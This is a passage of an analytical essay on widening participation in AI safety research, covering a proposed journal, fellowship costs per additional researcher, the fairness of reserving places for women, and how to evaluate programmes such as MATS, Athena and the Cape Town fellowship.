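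The panel has limited influence because its members advise and comment, while Bengio and a separate group of writers produce the text. Governments may nominate officials or already prominent academics, so a seat does not create a research post or help a newcomer. Giving countries equal places does not in itself improve gender balance, because each government chooses its nominee separately.

### A journal for the field

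Jehn and colleagues suggest a "diamond" open-access journal, which charges neither authors nor readers. This could help researchers at universities that cannot afford subscriptions or publication fees. But they note that the field may be too small to support one. By their count, it produces about 150 documents a year, so a journal that attracted a fifth of them would publish 30. They also note that an interdisciplinary field may do better to publish in other fields' journals and make connections there.

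The second argument has consequences for gender balance. If links with public health or psychology help bring in more women, moving papers from those fields' journals to a specialist one could make that harder. Jehn and colleagues also mention a cheaper option, a curated collection of preprints with reviews from services such as The Unjournal, which evaluates papers without publishing them. This would suit AI safety better than a journal, since many AI-safety researchers avoid journals for being slow.

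A journal or collection could also change the measured share of women or of Americans even if nobody joined or left the field, because forum posts that became indexed papers would enter the bibliographic databases.

### Cost, local networks and graduates who leave

Regional programmes appear cheaper than those in the main hubs, but much of the difference comes from the kind of research they do rather than their location, and the figures also include different expenses. For ten weeks in autumn 2026, MATS offers fellows $5,000 a month and a computing budget of $8,000 a month, or about $30,000 in total before housing, meals and travel. The $20,500 for Cape Town covers three months and includes accommodation, meals, travel and staff. Computing accounts for more than half of the MATS figure but only 2% of the Cape Town budget, although a company also donated computing time there.

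A more useful figure is the cost of each additional researcher. If a place costs *c*, a share *p* of participants are working in the field two years later, and a share *q* of similar people who did not take part are also working in it, then

cost per additional researcher = *c*/(*p* − *q*).

A programme with a low price per place can still cost more per additional researcher. If half of the Cape Town fellows stay in the field, and a quarter of all the fellows would have been in it without the fellowship, then every ten fellows include 2.5 additional researchers, at a cost of $82,000 each. A course that costs $6,000 a place and raises the share in the field from 5% to 10% would cost $120,000 per additional researcher. The shares in both examples are invented, because no programme here has published *q*.

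Small programmes may also give participants weak networks. AI Safety South Africa could at first afford only six fellows, which it said would be too few for the usual benefits, and it considered 12 to 15 ideal. It ended up with ten, and most of their mentors worked at universities and companies abroad. When a reader asked WhiteBox Research why its students should not simply visit Berkeley, Tan replied that many people in Southeast Asia would find that expensive or difficult, and that the field needs hubs in more regions. A programme in Manila reaches people who cannot make the trip, though each visitor to Berkeley may benefit more.

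Graduates of regional programmes may move to the hubs. Several programmes treat this as success. ILINA advertises places its alumni have won in other fellowships, and WhiteBox counts admission to programmes like MATS towards its goals. If a Kenyan researcher takes a job in London, the field gains someone from Kenya, but Nairobi loses a possible mentor. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the aim is to diversify the researchers or the places where they work.

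Local jobs would give more students a reason to stay. The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security's *About the Hub* lists research opportunities for 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student at the University of Cape Town. With only one doctoral place, most of these students would still have to look elsewhere for a research career. Funding a few postdoctoral posts might keep more people in the region than another introductory course would.

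### Is it fair to reserve places?

Some readers of the Athena announcement objected to favouring women, and one cited a review of research on academic hiring. In a 2003 audit of computer science departments in the United States and Canada, women with new doctorates received 0.55 job offers per application and men 0.19. At the University of Western Ontario, women were 23% of applicants for permanent-track posts in the 1990s and 36% of those hired. The reader concluded that male-dominated departments tend to favour women. Another reader replied that the same review examined six areas of possible bias and found equal treatment in three, an advantage for women in one and for men in two.

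In the computer science figures, women also received fewer offers than men because they applied for fewer jobs. Women applied for six jobs on average and received about 3.3 offers each, while men applied for 25 and received about 4.8. Women may have applied only where they had a good chance, which would raise their success rate without favouritism. If this pattern holds in AI safety, encouraging women to apply more widely could help without changing the selection rules.

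MATS's mentors passed men and women at nearly equal rates, so there is little evidence of bias at that stage that reserved places could correct. The case for a separate programme like Athena is different because it aims to get more women to apply. If its funding is new, it also takes no places from men in existing programmes, though it may use scarce mentor time that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

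Reserving money by country is an imprecise way to reach researchers who need it, because wealth and location do not always match. A fund that excluded only the United States and Britain would accept a professor at a rich university in Singapore but reject a refugee in London. Funders could instead set criteria based on the obstacle they want to remove, such as a lack of local grants or the need for a visa.

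### What a useful evaluation would record

| Stage | What to record | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Gender, discipline, country of origin and country of residence | People in the same disciplines and places who could have applied |
| Admission | Scores at each step and the final decision | Other applicants with similar scores |
| Two years later | Whether people still work in the field, where and in what role | Similar applicants who did not get a place |

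Recording the first two stages, application and selection, takes very little effort. APrIGF (2025), an internet-governance forum for the Asia-Pacific region, published the gender of everyone who applied for its fellowships. Women were 136 of the 379 applicants (36%) and 13 of the 26 people in its first selection. Because the forum released these numbers, anyone can calculate that about 10% of female applicants and 5% of male applicants were selected, a difference that could be due to chance with so few places.

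Sign-ups are a poor measure of participation. *Lessons from an ambitious alignment program* describes a programme of up to five weeks for which 298 people signed up and about 15 took part. The organiser blamed the low turnout on a late and disorganised start.

Measuring retention takes more effort, because it means contacting people years later, including those the programme turned down. MATS followed up the 36 participants in its spring 2024 extension about five months after it ended, and found that 75% had published their results in some form. Five months is too short to tell who will stay. The participants had also done well enough in the main programme to continue, so many might have published without the extension.

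Oversubscribed programmes could allocate places by lottery, as the economists' workshop did. The Cape Town organisers, for example, could shortlist the best 30 of their 1,000 applicants and draw ten by lot. The other 20 would be a fair comparison group, and the same number of people would get a place. Organisers who are sure of their top few choices could admit those directly and draw lots only for the remaining places.

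One round would be too small to be conclusive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 50% in the share still in the field, a trial needs nearly 60 people in each group. A programme with ten fellows a year would take six years to reach that number, but Athena, ILINA, WhiteBox and the Cape Town fellowship could pool their results if they asked the same questions two years after each round. Funders that support several programmes could make this a condition of their grants and pay for the follow-up.
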